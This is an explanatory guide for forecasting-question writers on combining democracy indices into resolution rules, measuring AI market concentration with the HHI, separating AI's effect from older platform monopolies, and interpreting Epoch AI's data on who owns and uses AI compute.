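The three indices' levels agree well because all three drifted downwards over the period. Agreement on yearly changes depends heavily on one or two years with large changes. Without 2017 and 2025, the correlation between yearly changes in the Freedom House and V-Dem scores is only 0.18. In 2024, for example, V-Dem's score fell by 0.04, Freedom House's rose by one point and the EIU's stayed the same. These are short series for a single country, so the exact figures mean little, but one would expect the indices to agree less on yearly changes than on levels.

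If two indices measure the same thing with independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them is

r = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If countries' true levels have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each index's errors have one of 0.05, the correlation between the two indices is 0.96. If true yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the errors in measuring them have one of 0.03, the correlation between the measured changes is only 0.31, even though the indices are no less accurate. A high correlation between levels across countries is therefore weak evidence that two indices are interchangeable for a question about change.

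### The rules applied to the American record

Before choosing a rule, the question writer has to set a threshold for each index. It's better to choose thresholds that the indices cross about equally often than to use the same share of each scale. A rule that requires two indices to fall by a tenth of their scales would have resolved no for 2025, even though the American LDI had its largest one-year fall on record.

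The table below uses falls of 0.05 for V-Dem's LDI, 3 points for Freedom House and 0.15 for the EIU. It covers 2011 to 2025, when all three have yearly changes.

| Rule | Years that resolve yes |
|---|---|
| V-Dem alone | 2017, 2025 |
| Freedom House alone | 2017, 2020, 2025 |
| EIU alone | 2025 |
| Any of three | 2017, 2020, 2025 |
| Two of three | 2017, 2025 |
| All three | 2025 |
| Average standardized change of −1.5 or lower | 2017, 2025 |

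This is only a rough test, because the thresholds were chosen with hindsight and V-Dem's figures come from version 16 of its dataset. A resolver in 2018 would have seen somewhat different figures.

Under the last rule, the resolver divides each index's change by the standard deviation of its past yearly changes and averages the three results. For the United States, the standard deviations from 2011 to 2024 are 0.027 for V-Dem, 1.2 for Freedom House and 0.031 for the EIU. The 2025 changes are then −6.7, −2.5 and −6.4 standard deviations, which average −5.2. By this measure, the EIU's fall of 0.20 is almost as extreme as V-Dem's fall of 0.18, because the EIU's score for the United States had never moved by more than 0.07 in a year.

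Unlike a vote, an average takes into account the size of each change, but the result depends on the comparison group. The EIU's fall is extreme by American standards but unremarkable next to Nepal's 0.59. A single index can also decide the outcome. V-Dem's −6.7 would have produced an average of −2.2 even if the other two scores had not moved. A writer who uses an average should state the standard deviations in the question.

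The criteria should also name the indices. The phrase "any major democracy index" could include the Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 to +10. According to Pew, Polity lowered the United States from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, so the country no longer counted as a democracy. Pew leaves Polity out of its charts because the project lacks consistent funding and no longer publishes annual updates.

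### How often a rule gives a false yes

Suppose nothing has changed in a country, but each index has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chances of a false yes are:

- Any of three: 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent
- Two of three: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent
- All three: 0.05³ = 0.01 per cent

The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Freedom House says its analysts use news articles, local contacts and reports by non-governmental organizations. V-Dem's experts and the EIU's analysts presumably read much of the same material. Nord and colleagues repeatedly cite Freedom House's country pages in their report, but V-Dem's experts may not have used those pages for their ratings.

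A shared mood could have the same effect. The EIU thinks media attention to the United States has probably created the impression that democracy is declining everywhere. Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, point out that it's hard to know whether such narratives influence the experts who rate countries.

A simple model shows how much this matters. It assumes that in some share of cases either all three publishers make the same mistake or none does, and that in the rest their errors are independent. That share equals the correlation between any two indices' false crossings.

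| Correlation between false crossings | Any of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 8.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

As the correlation rises, the false yes rate under every rule moves towards the 5 per cent of a single index. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly triples the rate for two of three, and almost removes the advantage of requiring all three. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and we can't infer it from the correlations between American scores, because indices also move together when a country really changes.

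A source with different weaknesses can add more than a third expert index would. Baron and colleagues compare V-Dem's scores for Turkey with Little and Meng's index of countable facts. The two moved together until about 2012. V-Dem's score then fell sharply, while the factual index stayed at about the same level until 2020. To explain the gap, Baron and colleagues checked a dataset of political events and found surges in 2013, when the government violently suppressed protests, and in 2016, when it arrested opponents after a failed coup. They conclude that the factual index probably missed a real decline in democracy.

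Their event dataset would make a poor trigger by itself, since it counts a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest as one event each. It's more useful to a panel that has to decide which of two conflicting indices to believe.

### Early warnings and verdicts

A rule that rarely gives a false yes may also miss real declines. Suppose that a real decline occurs in 10 per cent of cases, that each index detects 60 per cent of them, and that each still has a 5 per cent false crossing rate. With a correlation of 0.3 for both detections and false crossings, the rules perform as follows:

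| Rule | Real declines detected | Yes resolutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One named source | 60% | 57% |
| Any of three | 84% | 45% |
| Two of three | 63% | 78% |
| All three | 33% | 71% |

The any-of-three rule is best for an early warning. Under these assumptions, more than half of its yes resolutions are false alarms, but that's acceptable if a yes only leads someone to look more closely. The question can also resolve yes as soon as the first index crosses its threshold.

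The window should be short, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each year it covers. If the indices' errors are independent, that chance reaches 54 per cent over five years. To keep the yearly chance at 5 per cent, a question writer has to set stricter thresholds, so that each index has only a 1.7 per cent chance of a false crossing.

Requiring two of the three indices to show a decline is the best rule for a question whose answer people will cite as a finding that a country has declined. In this example, requiring all three misses more real declines (two thirds of them), and when all three do agree, the reason is more often a mistake they share.

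For a question about a leader who escapes the control of courts and legislature, the LDI alone is still usually a better choice than any vote. Two of three is more suitable for a broader question about democratic decline, such as this one:

> The question resolves yes if at least two of these three conditions are met for the United States. First, v2x_libdem is at least 0.05 lower for 2028 than for 2027, with both values taken from the first release of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset that covers 2028. Second, the total score in *Freedom in the World 2029* is at least 3 points lower than in *Freedom in the World 2028*. Third, the overall score in the EIU's *Democracy Index 2028* is at least 0.15 lower than in its *Democracy Index 2027*. Only editions published by 30 June 2029 count. The Freedom House and EIU scores used are those first published in each edition.

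If one index is published late, the question can still resolve yes under this rule when the other two both indicate yes. If those two disagree, the resolver would need a separate instruction for handling the missing index.

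## Measuring market shares, and separating AI from older platform monopolies

A country's democracy scores can stay the same while two or three companies take over its AI industry. Forecasting questions about that kind of power usually rely on market shares, which come from company accounts and market research firms instead of country experts. Market shares are simple to calculate, but it's much harder to decide what to count and to tell how much of the measured concentration predates generative AI.

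### From a list of shares to one number

Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The four-firm share adds up the four largest shares, so here it is 100 per cent. It would also be 100 per cent if one company had 97 per cent and three others had 1 per cent each, which makes it a poor measure for markets with only a few companies.

Large companies count for more in the HHI because of the squaring:

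HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The largest company has 40 per cent of the market but contributes more than half of the HHI. With shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the HHI would be 9,412, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly. Some researchers write shares as fractions, which turns 3,000 into 0.30, so question writers have to state the scale.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same level of concentration. For an HHI of 3,000, that number is about 3.3. Most forecasters will find it easier to picture than the index itself.

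If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. A merger of the two smallest companies in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. A published share of 40 per cent may have been rounded from anything between 39.5 and 40.5, so its square could be off by about 40 points either way. If a threshold is only 20 points from the current HHI, rounding could decide the answer.

### What the 1,800 mark is for

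Many articles about AI call a market "highly concentrated" when its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold comes from the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. Under *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence.

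A market with five companies of equal size has an HHI of 2,000, and one with six has an HHI of 1,667, so the threshold for the merger presumption falls between the two. Many ordinary markets are above it. The presumption applies only to mergers, so it doesn't cover companies that grow without buying others.

The agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the 2010 guidelines also required an increase of more than 200 points. A market with an HHI of 2,000 stopped counting as highly concentrated in 2010 and counted again in 2023, even if no company's share had changed. The current threshold looks fairly safe for now. According to *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025), FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, a Trump appointee, kept the 2023 guidelines partly for the sake of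 stability. But a question that runs to 2030 should specify the HHI number instead of using the label "highly concentrated".

### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

A preprint by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has the most convenient set of HHI figures for AI. It measures each layer of the supply chain on the same scale, from the models that people use back to the machines and minerals used to make the chips. The last column below is calculated from the HHI.

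| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into a working AI chip | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

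Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among the companies that the public debate focuses on and rises steeply among their suppliers. This is hard to dispute for the chip-making steps, since ASML is the only maker of its machines and only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory. The conclusion is less certain for the first two rows.

The model-usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, its provider shares gave an HHI of 1,149. The data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps and businesses that buy access directly from a developer. Many customers presumably use a routing platform to switch between models, so their usage is probably spread out. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity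 that month. Akimitsu calls the model-usage figure a proxy and warns that it changes from month to month.

The cloud figure is the sum of the squared shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the third quarter of 2025 (29² + 20² + 13²), so it leaves out more than a third of the market. Akimitsu squares only the shares of companies that a source names, so each HHI is a lower bound. If the remaining 38 per cent belonged to companies as large as Google's cloud business, the HHI would be about 1,890, above the American mark, but the other providers are much smaller. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, entered the top ten with quarterly revenue of just over $1.5 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of the market. If no other provider had more than 4 per cent, the HHI would be at most about 1,560.

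Some of the higher figures depend on a single estimate. The 8,100 for packaging is TSMC's 90 per cent share squared, and if the true share were 85 per cent, the HHI would be about 7,200. Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI chips, only a leading share of 86 per cent, which contributes 7,396 points. Stead and Hobbs give Nvidia 83 per cent, which contributes 6,889, so a difference of three percentage points between the two sources moves the index by about 500.

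At the far end of the chain, Akimitsu measures concentration by country instead of by company. Gallium has an HHI of 9,804 because China produces 99 per cent of it, but that figure doesn't measure how many Chinese companies compete to do so. For frontier models released in 2025, Akimitsu puts the HHI at around 490 when each developer counts separately. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, so the HHI by country is about 4,000. Country shares make sense if a government can act for all its producers, as China did when it restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. They would be misleading in a question about whether one company dominates AI.

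### The same market with different shares

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an HHI of 0.036 for AI models, or 360 on the usual scale. That is less than a third of Akimitsu's figure for model usage, but the two figures count different things. Cen and colleagues searched for news about 36 model providers from November 2022 onwards and used a language model to extract relationships between organizations, such as investments, partnerships and supply deals. A company's share is its share of these relationships. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts as one relationship for that month, as would a small software partnership. Cen and colleagues note that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher HHI.

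A resolver can still use their index to see how many companies have ties to the model industry, but not to determine whether a few companies control the market. The index's coverage is also best for companies that appear often in English-language news.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in the whole network is rising over time. Two of their three measures support this: the share of relationships held by the top 10 per cent of companies, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies are equal and approaches 1 when one has everything. Their third measure, the equivalent number of equal firms, also rises, but that means the HHI is falling. The Gini coefficient can rise while the HHI falls. For example, if 95 tiny companies with 5 per cent between them join a market of five equal companies, the HHI falls from 2,000 to about 1,800 while the Gini coefficient jumps from 0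 to 0.9. Because tiny companies can raise the Gini coefficient this much without any large company gaining share, the HHI is usually the better choice for a question about a dominant company.

The choice of share matters just as much for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A writer could use the number of users, revenue, or API traffic, meaning the requests that other companies' software sends to a model. Developers rarely publish all three on a comparable basis, so the shares in this table are invented:

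| Company | Users | Revenue | API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, popular with people who don't pay | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| B, comes with phones and a search engine | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| C, sells mainly to businesses | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| D, offers cheap open models | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| E | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| F | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| **Four-firm share** | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| **HHI** | 4,288 | 3,338 | 1,778 |
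| **Equivalent equal firms** | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

Company A dominates the market by users but has an equal rival by revenue, and the market isn't highly concentrated under the American guidelines if shares are measured by API traffic. The four-firm share is the same for users and revenue, although the HHI differs by 950 points. If B bought D, the HHI would rise by 250 points for users, 880 for API traffic and exactly 100 for revenue. The guidelines require an increase of more than 100, so the agencies could presume harm based on users or API traffic, but not revenue.

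Each measure of market share suits a different kind of power. User numbers are the best guide to influence over what people read and believe. Revenue shows who has money for chips, staff and lobbying, and API traffic shows which companies' products other businesses have built into their own.

The raw figures need checking before they go into an HHI. Someone who uses three assistants appears in three companies' user counts, so the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. Revenue can count the same sale twice when one company resells another's model. For example, Cen and colleagues report that IBM rents models from OpenAI for some clients and that ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Measuring traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, gives more weight to cheap models and models that write long answers.

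### What was already concentrated before AI

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta dominated large markets before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A question about whether "AI companies" will control more than half of some market in 2028 can therefore resolve yes because of a position one of them won fifteen years earlier. Question writers can try to isolate AI's effect by restricting the market to AI products, comparing the share with its trend before 2022, or checking whether AI entrants gain on the incumbents. Search and cloud computing are good tests because AI has changed both.

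#### An AI-only market

A question writer who wants to restrict a market to AI products must define which products it includes. American competition authorities often ask whether a single company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent, or worsen its terms in some other way. If too many customers would switch to something outside the market, the definition is too narrow.

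For search, it's hard to find a boundary that passes, because Google shows AI summaries on the same page as ordinary results and people can put the same question to a search engine or a chatbot. In October 2025, in a decision included in Cen and colleagues' dataset, the British Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows stricter rules. The designation included Google's AI summaries and its AI search mode, so the authority did not treat them as a separate market.

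Widening the market definition can change the HHI a lot. Google already handled roughly nine in ten web searches when ChatGPT came out, which contributes about 8,100 points to the HHI. Suppose that for every 100 web searches people now also put 20 questions to AI assistants, and that Google's own assistant answers four of them. Google's share of the combined market is then 94 out of 120, or 78 per cent, which contributes about 6,100 points. The writer's choice of the wider market alone lowers the HHI by about 2,000 points.

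In cloud computing, one could define a market for renting AI chips. Specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, do little else. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out AI chips, and the usual market totals don't separate that business from the rest of their cloud revenue. Counting only neoclouds would make CoreWeave look dominant while leaving out its three largest competitors.

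#### The trend before 2022

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined cloud share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025. Synergy has named generative AI as the main driver of changes in the market. But these figures aren't enough to establish that AI is concentrating cloud computing, because they all come from after ChatGPT's release. A rise of one point a year would be an acceleration if the combined share was flat before 2022, but a slowdown if it was already rising by two points a year.

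Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) reports that Amazon's share fell from over 32 per cent in 2021 to just under 30 per cent. The market leader has therefore lost share during the AI boom, while the combined share of the top three has risen. The HHI may not change at all in such a case. If Microsoft and Google had 17 and 10 per cent in 2021 (invented figures), the sum of the three companies' squared shares was about 1,410 then and is about the same now, although their combined share rose by three points.

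The trend test works even less well for search. With a share of around 90 per cent, Google had little room to gain. If AI has prevented a decline in that share, the share will stay flat and the test will show no effect. A clear fall would be more informative, though an antitrust ruling could also cause one.

Figures used to measure a trend have to come from the same series. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* credits Synergy for its figure of 68 per cent for the three companies in the last quarter of 2025, but the individual shares Synergy published for that quarter add up to 63 per cent. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67 per cent. A resolver who compares Synergy's 63 per cent with CRN's 67 per cent finds a rise of four points, while one who uses only CRN's figures finds a fall of one. CRN's higher figures probably cover only public cloud services,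 although both articles describe them as shares of all enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure.

#### Entrants against incumbents

The entrant test identifies who is winning the business that AI creates. According to FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*, Synergy estimated that neocloud revenue grew by 205 per cent in a year and passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That was about 5 per cent of a market worth roughly $99 billion.

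The incumbents grew too. The quarterly market rose from $68 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Applying Synergy's percentages to these totals gives the top three revenue of about $41 billion and $67 billion, so they captured two thirds of the growth. The neoclouds took business mostly from the older and smaller providers in the rest of the market. So AI has let new companies into cloud computing, but so far they haven't weakened the three largest as a group.

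Some entrants also have close ties to incumbents. Cen and colleagues cite reports that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which TechInsights lists among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers. If OpenAI gains market share, Microsoft benefits too. A question about entrants should name them and set the size of incumbent stake above which a company no longer counts as an entrant.

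The main difficulty in measuring market shares in search is that many entrants aren't search engines. A tracker that compares only search engines doesn't count the questions people ask a chatbot instead, so Google's share could stay at 90 per cent while Google loses a large part of its audience. The number of Google searches, if available, would be more informative than its market share.

Of the three remedies, the entrant test works best for cloud computing because revenue estimates cover both the incumbents and most of their new rivals. No remedy works well for search until someone publishes regular figures that cover search engines and assistants together. A question about cloud computing can also build the recent trend into its threshold:

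> The question resolves yes if Synergy Research Group's first release on cloud market shares for the third quarter of 2028 gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined share of at least 69 per cent of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services. If Synergy has revised its figure of 63 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the threshold moves by the same amount. Figures for public cloud services alone do not count.

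If the share rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 66 per cent by then, so reaching 69 per cent requires it to rise twice as fast. The forecasting question's title should be about whether cloud concentration will accelerate, since the resolution rule doesn't test whether AI is the reason.

### When a high share gives little power

Many economists object to using concentration as a measure of market power, which is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too many customers. Akimitsu summarizes several of their arguments. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton warn against inferring market power directly from concentration. Shapiro argues that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, and that a broad national figure may not correspond to any real market. Syverson stresses that conclusions depend on how one defines and measures market power.

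Research on the American economy gives these objections some support. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally, as would happen if national chains opened branches in towns that already had local shops. Benkard and colleagues found that the median HHI in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. The Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* cautions that even in a properly defined market, how informative these measures are depends on the circumstances.

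Akimitsu replies that the layers of the AI supply chain avoid the problem of boundaries because they have no easy substitutes. This is convincing for ASML's machines, which have no competitor, but much less so for assistants. A company with 60 per cent of users may be unable to charge more if those users can move to a rival in a few minutes. Its position is stronger if the assistant stores years of personal history or comes installed on users' phones, but the HHI is the same in both cases.

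A supplier can also have a great deal of power when its product is a small share of a buyer's costs. When the price of an input rises slightly, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, even a tenfold price increase would make the chip only 0.9 per cent more expensive. The chip's maker would hardly notice the increase, but could not produce anything without gallium. Akimitsu therefore argues that the danger is losing the supply.

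Market shares can miss a change in dependence altogether. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may look much the same, but the remaining partner can now do it serious harm. An AI company that moves all its computing to a single cloud provider is in a similar position, and the cloud market's HHI would hardly change.

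Question writers can measure market power more directly by asking what a company does with its market share. For example, they could ask whether the leading cloud provider will raise its list price for a named service by at least 10 per cent and still have at least the same share a year later. That would be fairly good evidence of market power, provided its rivals' prices and costs hadn't also risen. To test for control over a bottleneck, they could ask whether a supplier will publicly refuse to serve a named competitor. These events may be rare, and a company that everyone depends on may never need to refuse anyone.

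## Using data on who owns AI compute

Question writers need to know who owns the chips before they can judge how far AI developers depend on their cloud providers. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It publishes a dataset on who owns the world's AI computing capacity, or "compute", and since September 2026 it has also published one on how much compute the leading developers use.

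### From chip sales to owners

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI therefore starts by estimating how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or produced, mainly from their revenue and average prices, and then allocates the chips to buyers.

Google's own chips (TPUs) and Amazon's (Trainium) are easy to allocate because the dataset assigns all of them through 2025 to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to allocate. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of large customers but doesn't name them, so Epoch infers from the wording which companies it means. Epoch then splits the revenue among them using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Most of these estimates date from 2024 or early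 2025, and Epoch adjusts them for later quarters by judgement. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11 to about 13 per cent, because a constant share would have implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell during a building boom.

Large buyers also pay less, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they account for a share *h* of sales and receive a discount *d*, their number of chips exceeds what their revenue share implies by the factor

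(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With half of sales and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, that is 3 to 6 per cent more chips.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. This ignores memory and the speed of connections between chips, so Epoch AI considers the conversion approximate and most accurate for training models. For other work, the choice of unit can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

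The remaining compute is grouped as "Other". This group holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, spread over dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects outside the United States, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. Because "Other" combines many owners, a resolver should never square its share to calculate an HHI.

The dataset mostly counts chips when the maker books the revenue, which can be months before they run in a data centre. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the stock sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

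### Why two thirds became 71 per cent

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data wasn't final, and its key findings still ended with 2025 in September 2026. Epoch calls the five companies "hyperscalers", which is a better name than "cloud companies" because Meta has no cloud division.

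In April 2026, however, Epoch AI had said that the same five companies controlled about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Both statements appear to cover the same period. The most likely explanation for the difference is a data error that Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership dataset records on 15 April. The dataset had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent.

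A total inflated by 5 per cent would explain the change in percentages. If the five owned 71 per cent of 20 million H100e, they had 14.2 million, which is 68 per cent of an inflated total of 21 million. The same error would turn 63 per cent into 60 for early 2024. This is an inference, because Epoch doesn't link the correction to the new percentages. The changelog's other entry added estimates of chips smuggled to China, which probably moved compute out of "Other" without changing the total.

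The correction hardly affects the trend, a rise of seven or eight points in either version. But a resolver who combines the old 60% with the new 71% gets a rise of 11 points, and one who combines the new 63% with the old two thirds gets a rise of less than four. The date on a web page may not show which version its figures come from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is dated 6 April, before the correction, yet it now gives the figure as "over 70%". Epoch presumably edited the text and kept the date.

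The underlying chip-sales data have had larger revisions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for that dataset reports that new assumptions raised the estimated compute of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent in January 2026. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon. The table shows roughly how revisions of these sizes would change shares at the end of 2025.

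| Revision | Share of the five companies | Share of the company concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips no longer counted twice | +3 points | Oracle: almost no change |
| TPU compute raised by 36% | +1.5 points | Google: +4 points |
| Trainium2 chips cut to 1.4 million | −1 point | Amazon: −3 points |

A mistake in estimating Google's or Amazon's own chips changes both the five companies' compute and the world total, so it partly cancels out in their joint share. It affects a single company's share much more. A question about whether Google will own 30 per cent of the world's compute therefore needs a wider margin than one about the five together.

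### Three companies or five

Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, which is incompatible with Epoch's figures. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 11 to 12 per cent of the total, and the size of the April correction suggests that Oracle had about 5 per cent. Subtracting both from the five companies' combined 71 per cent leaves about 55 per cent for the other three. Stead and Hobbs may have applied the five-company figure to only three companies, or used a source that defines compute differently.

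Suppose the question is whether the three companies will own at least two thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. A forecaster who trusts Stead and Hobbs will think they already do and answer about 90 per cent. But if the resolver uses Epoch's data, the companies' share must rise by about 12 percentage points in two years for the question to resolve yes. A question about "the largest cloud companies" is even more ambiguous, because for 2025 it would resolve yes if the resolver counted five companies and no if the resolver counted three.

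Some unrelated figures are also close enough to be confused. Synergy's 63 per cent is the share of cloud revenue held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it equals the five hyperscalers' share of compute in early 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. That figure measures where the chips are and is separate from the 71 per cent that five companies own.

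### Owning, renting, using and cutting off

Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, shows how ownership data can miss a shift in power. SpaceX owns it, and its AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used it until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The deal moved about 280,000 H100 equivalents of compute from one frontier developer to a competitor without changing any owner's share.

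Epoch's second dataset covers the use of AI chips, which includes research, training and running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025. The last two columns draw on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, million H100e (90% range) | Main evidence | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
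| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own figure for power capacity | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Estimated share of Google's chips | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A leaked OpenAI memo on its power capacity | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Estimated share of Meta's chips | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Company statements on its data centres | SpaceX |

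The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch converts into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. An estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same result. For Anthropic, the main source is a competitor's opinion, given in a memo that puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips.

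Epoch's estimate for DeepMind depends most on guesswork. Epoch starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69 per cent were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half. That comes to 46 per cent of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

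A question about which developer uses the most compute would therefore have a clear answer based on weak evidence. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the ranges imply only about a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind.

A percentage of world compute is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 9 per cent of all chips sold, 11 per cent of those running if installation takes one quarter, and 15 per cent if it takes two. The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million running if installation takes one quarter. Use is thus much less concentrated than ownership, but this may change. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start from 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world total, their combined share will double in two and a half years.

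Neither dataset measures the ability to cut someone off from compute, but the documentation on use gives some evidence of dependence. It estimates that Trainium2 chips, all of which belong to Amazon, accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, so losing them would have severely harmed Anthropic. But Anthropic probably also used more than half of all running Trainium2 chips, so Amazon would have had to find another customer for them. How much leverage either side has depends on contract terms, notice periods and spare capacity elsewhere, most of which are private.

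A developer can also profit from compute that it doesn't direct. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers and shared the revenue with OpenAI until a renegotiation in April 2026, but OpenAI probably couldn't have moved the chips that ran them to research. Governments may have more power to cut off compute than any owner in the dataset. The United States stopped official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China without owning the chips. A forecasting question about the power to cut off compute could be whether a named provider will end a named developer's access before their contract expires.

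### A question on ownership

Direct purchases by developers could soon change what the ownership figures mean. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to buy about 600,000 TPUv7 chips in 2026, or 1.4 million H100e. That would be about 2 per cent of the world total if the total triples to 60 million H100e, as it roughly tripled in 2025. The five hyperscalers' share would be lower than if Google had bought the same chips, but Anthropic, a leading AI developer, would depend less on the companies that rent it compute.

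It may not always be clear who the buyer is. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Epoch assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and credits Colossus 2 to xAI although outside investors own part of it. A question should use the dataset's assignments, since a resolver can't investigate each contract.

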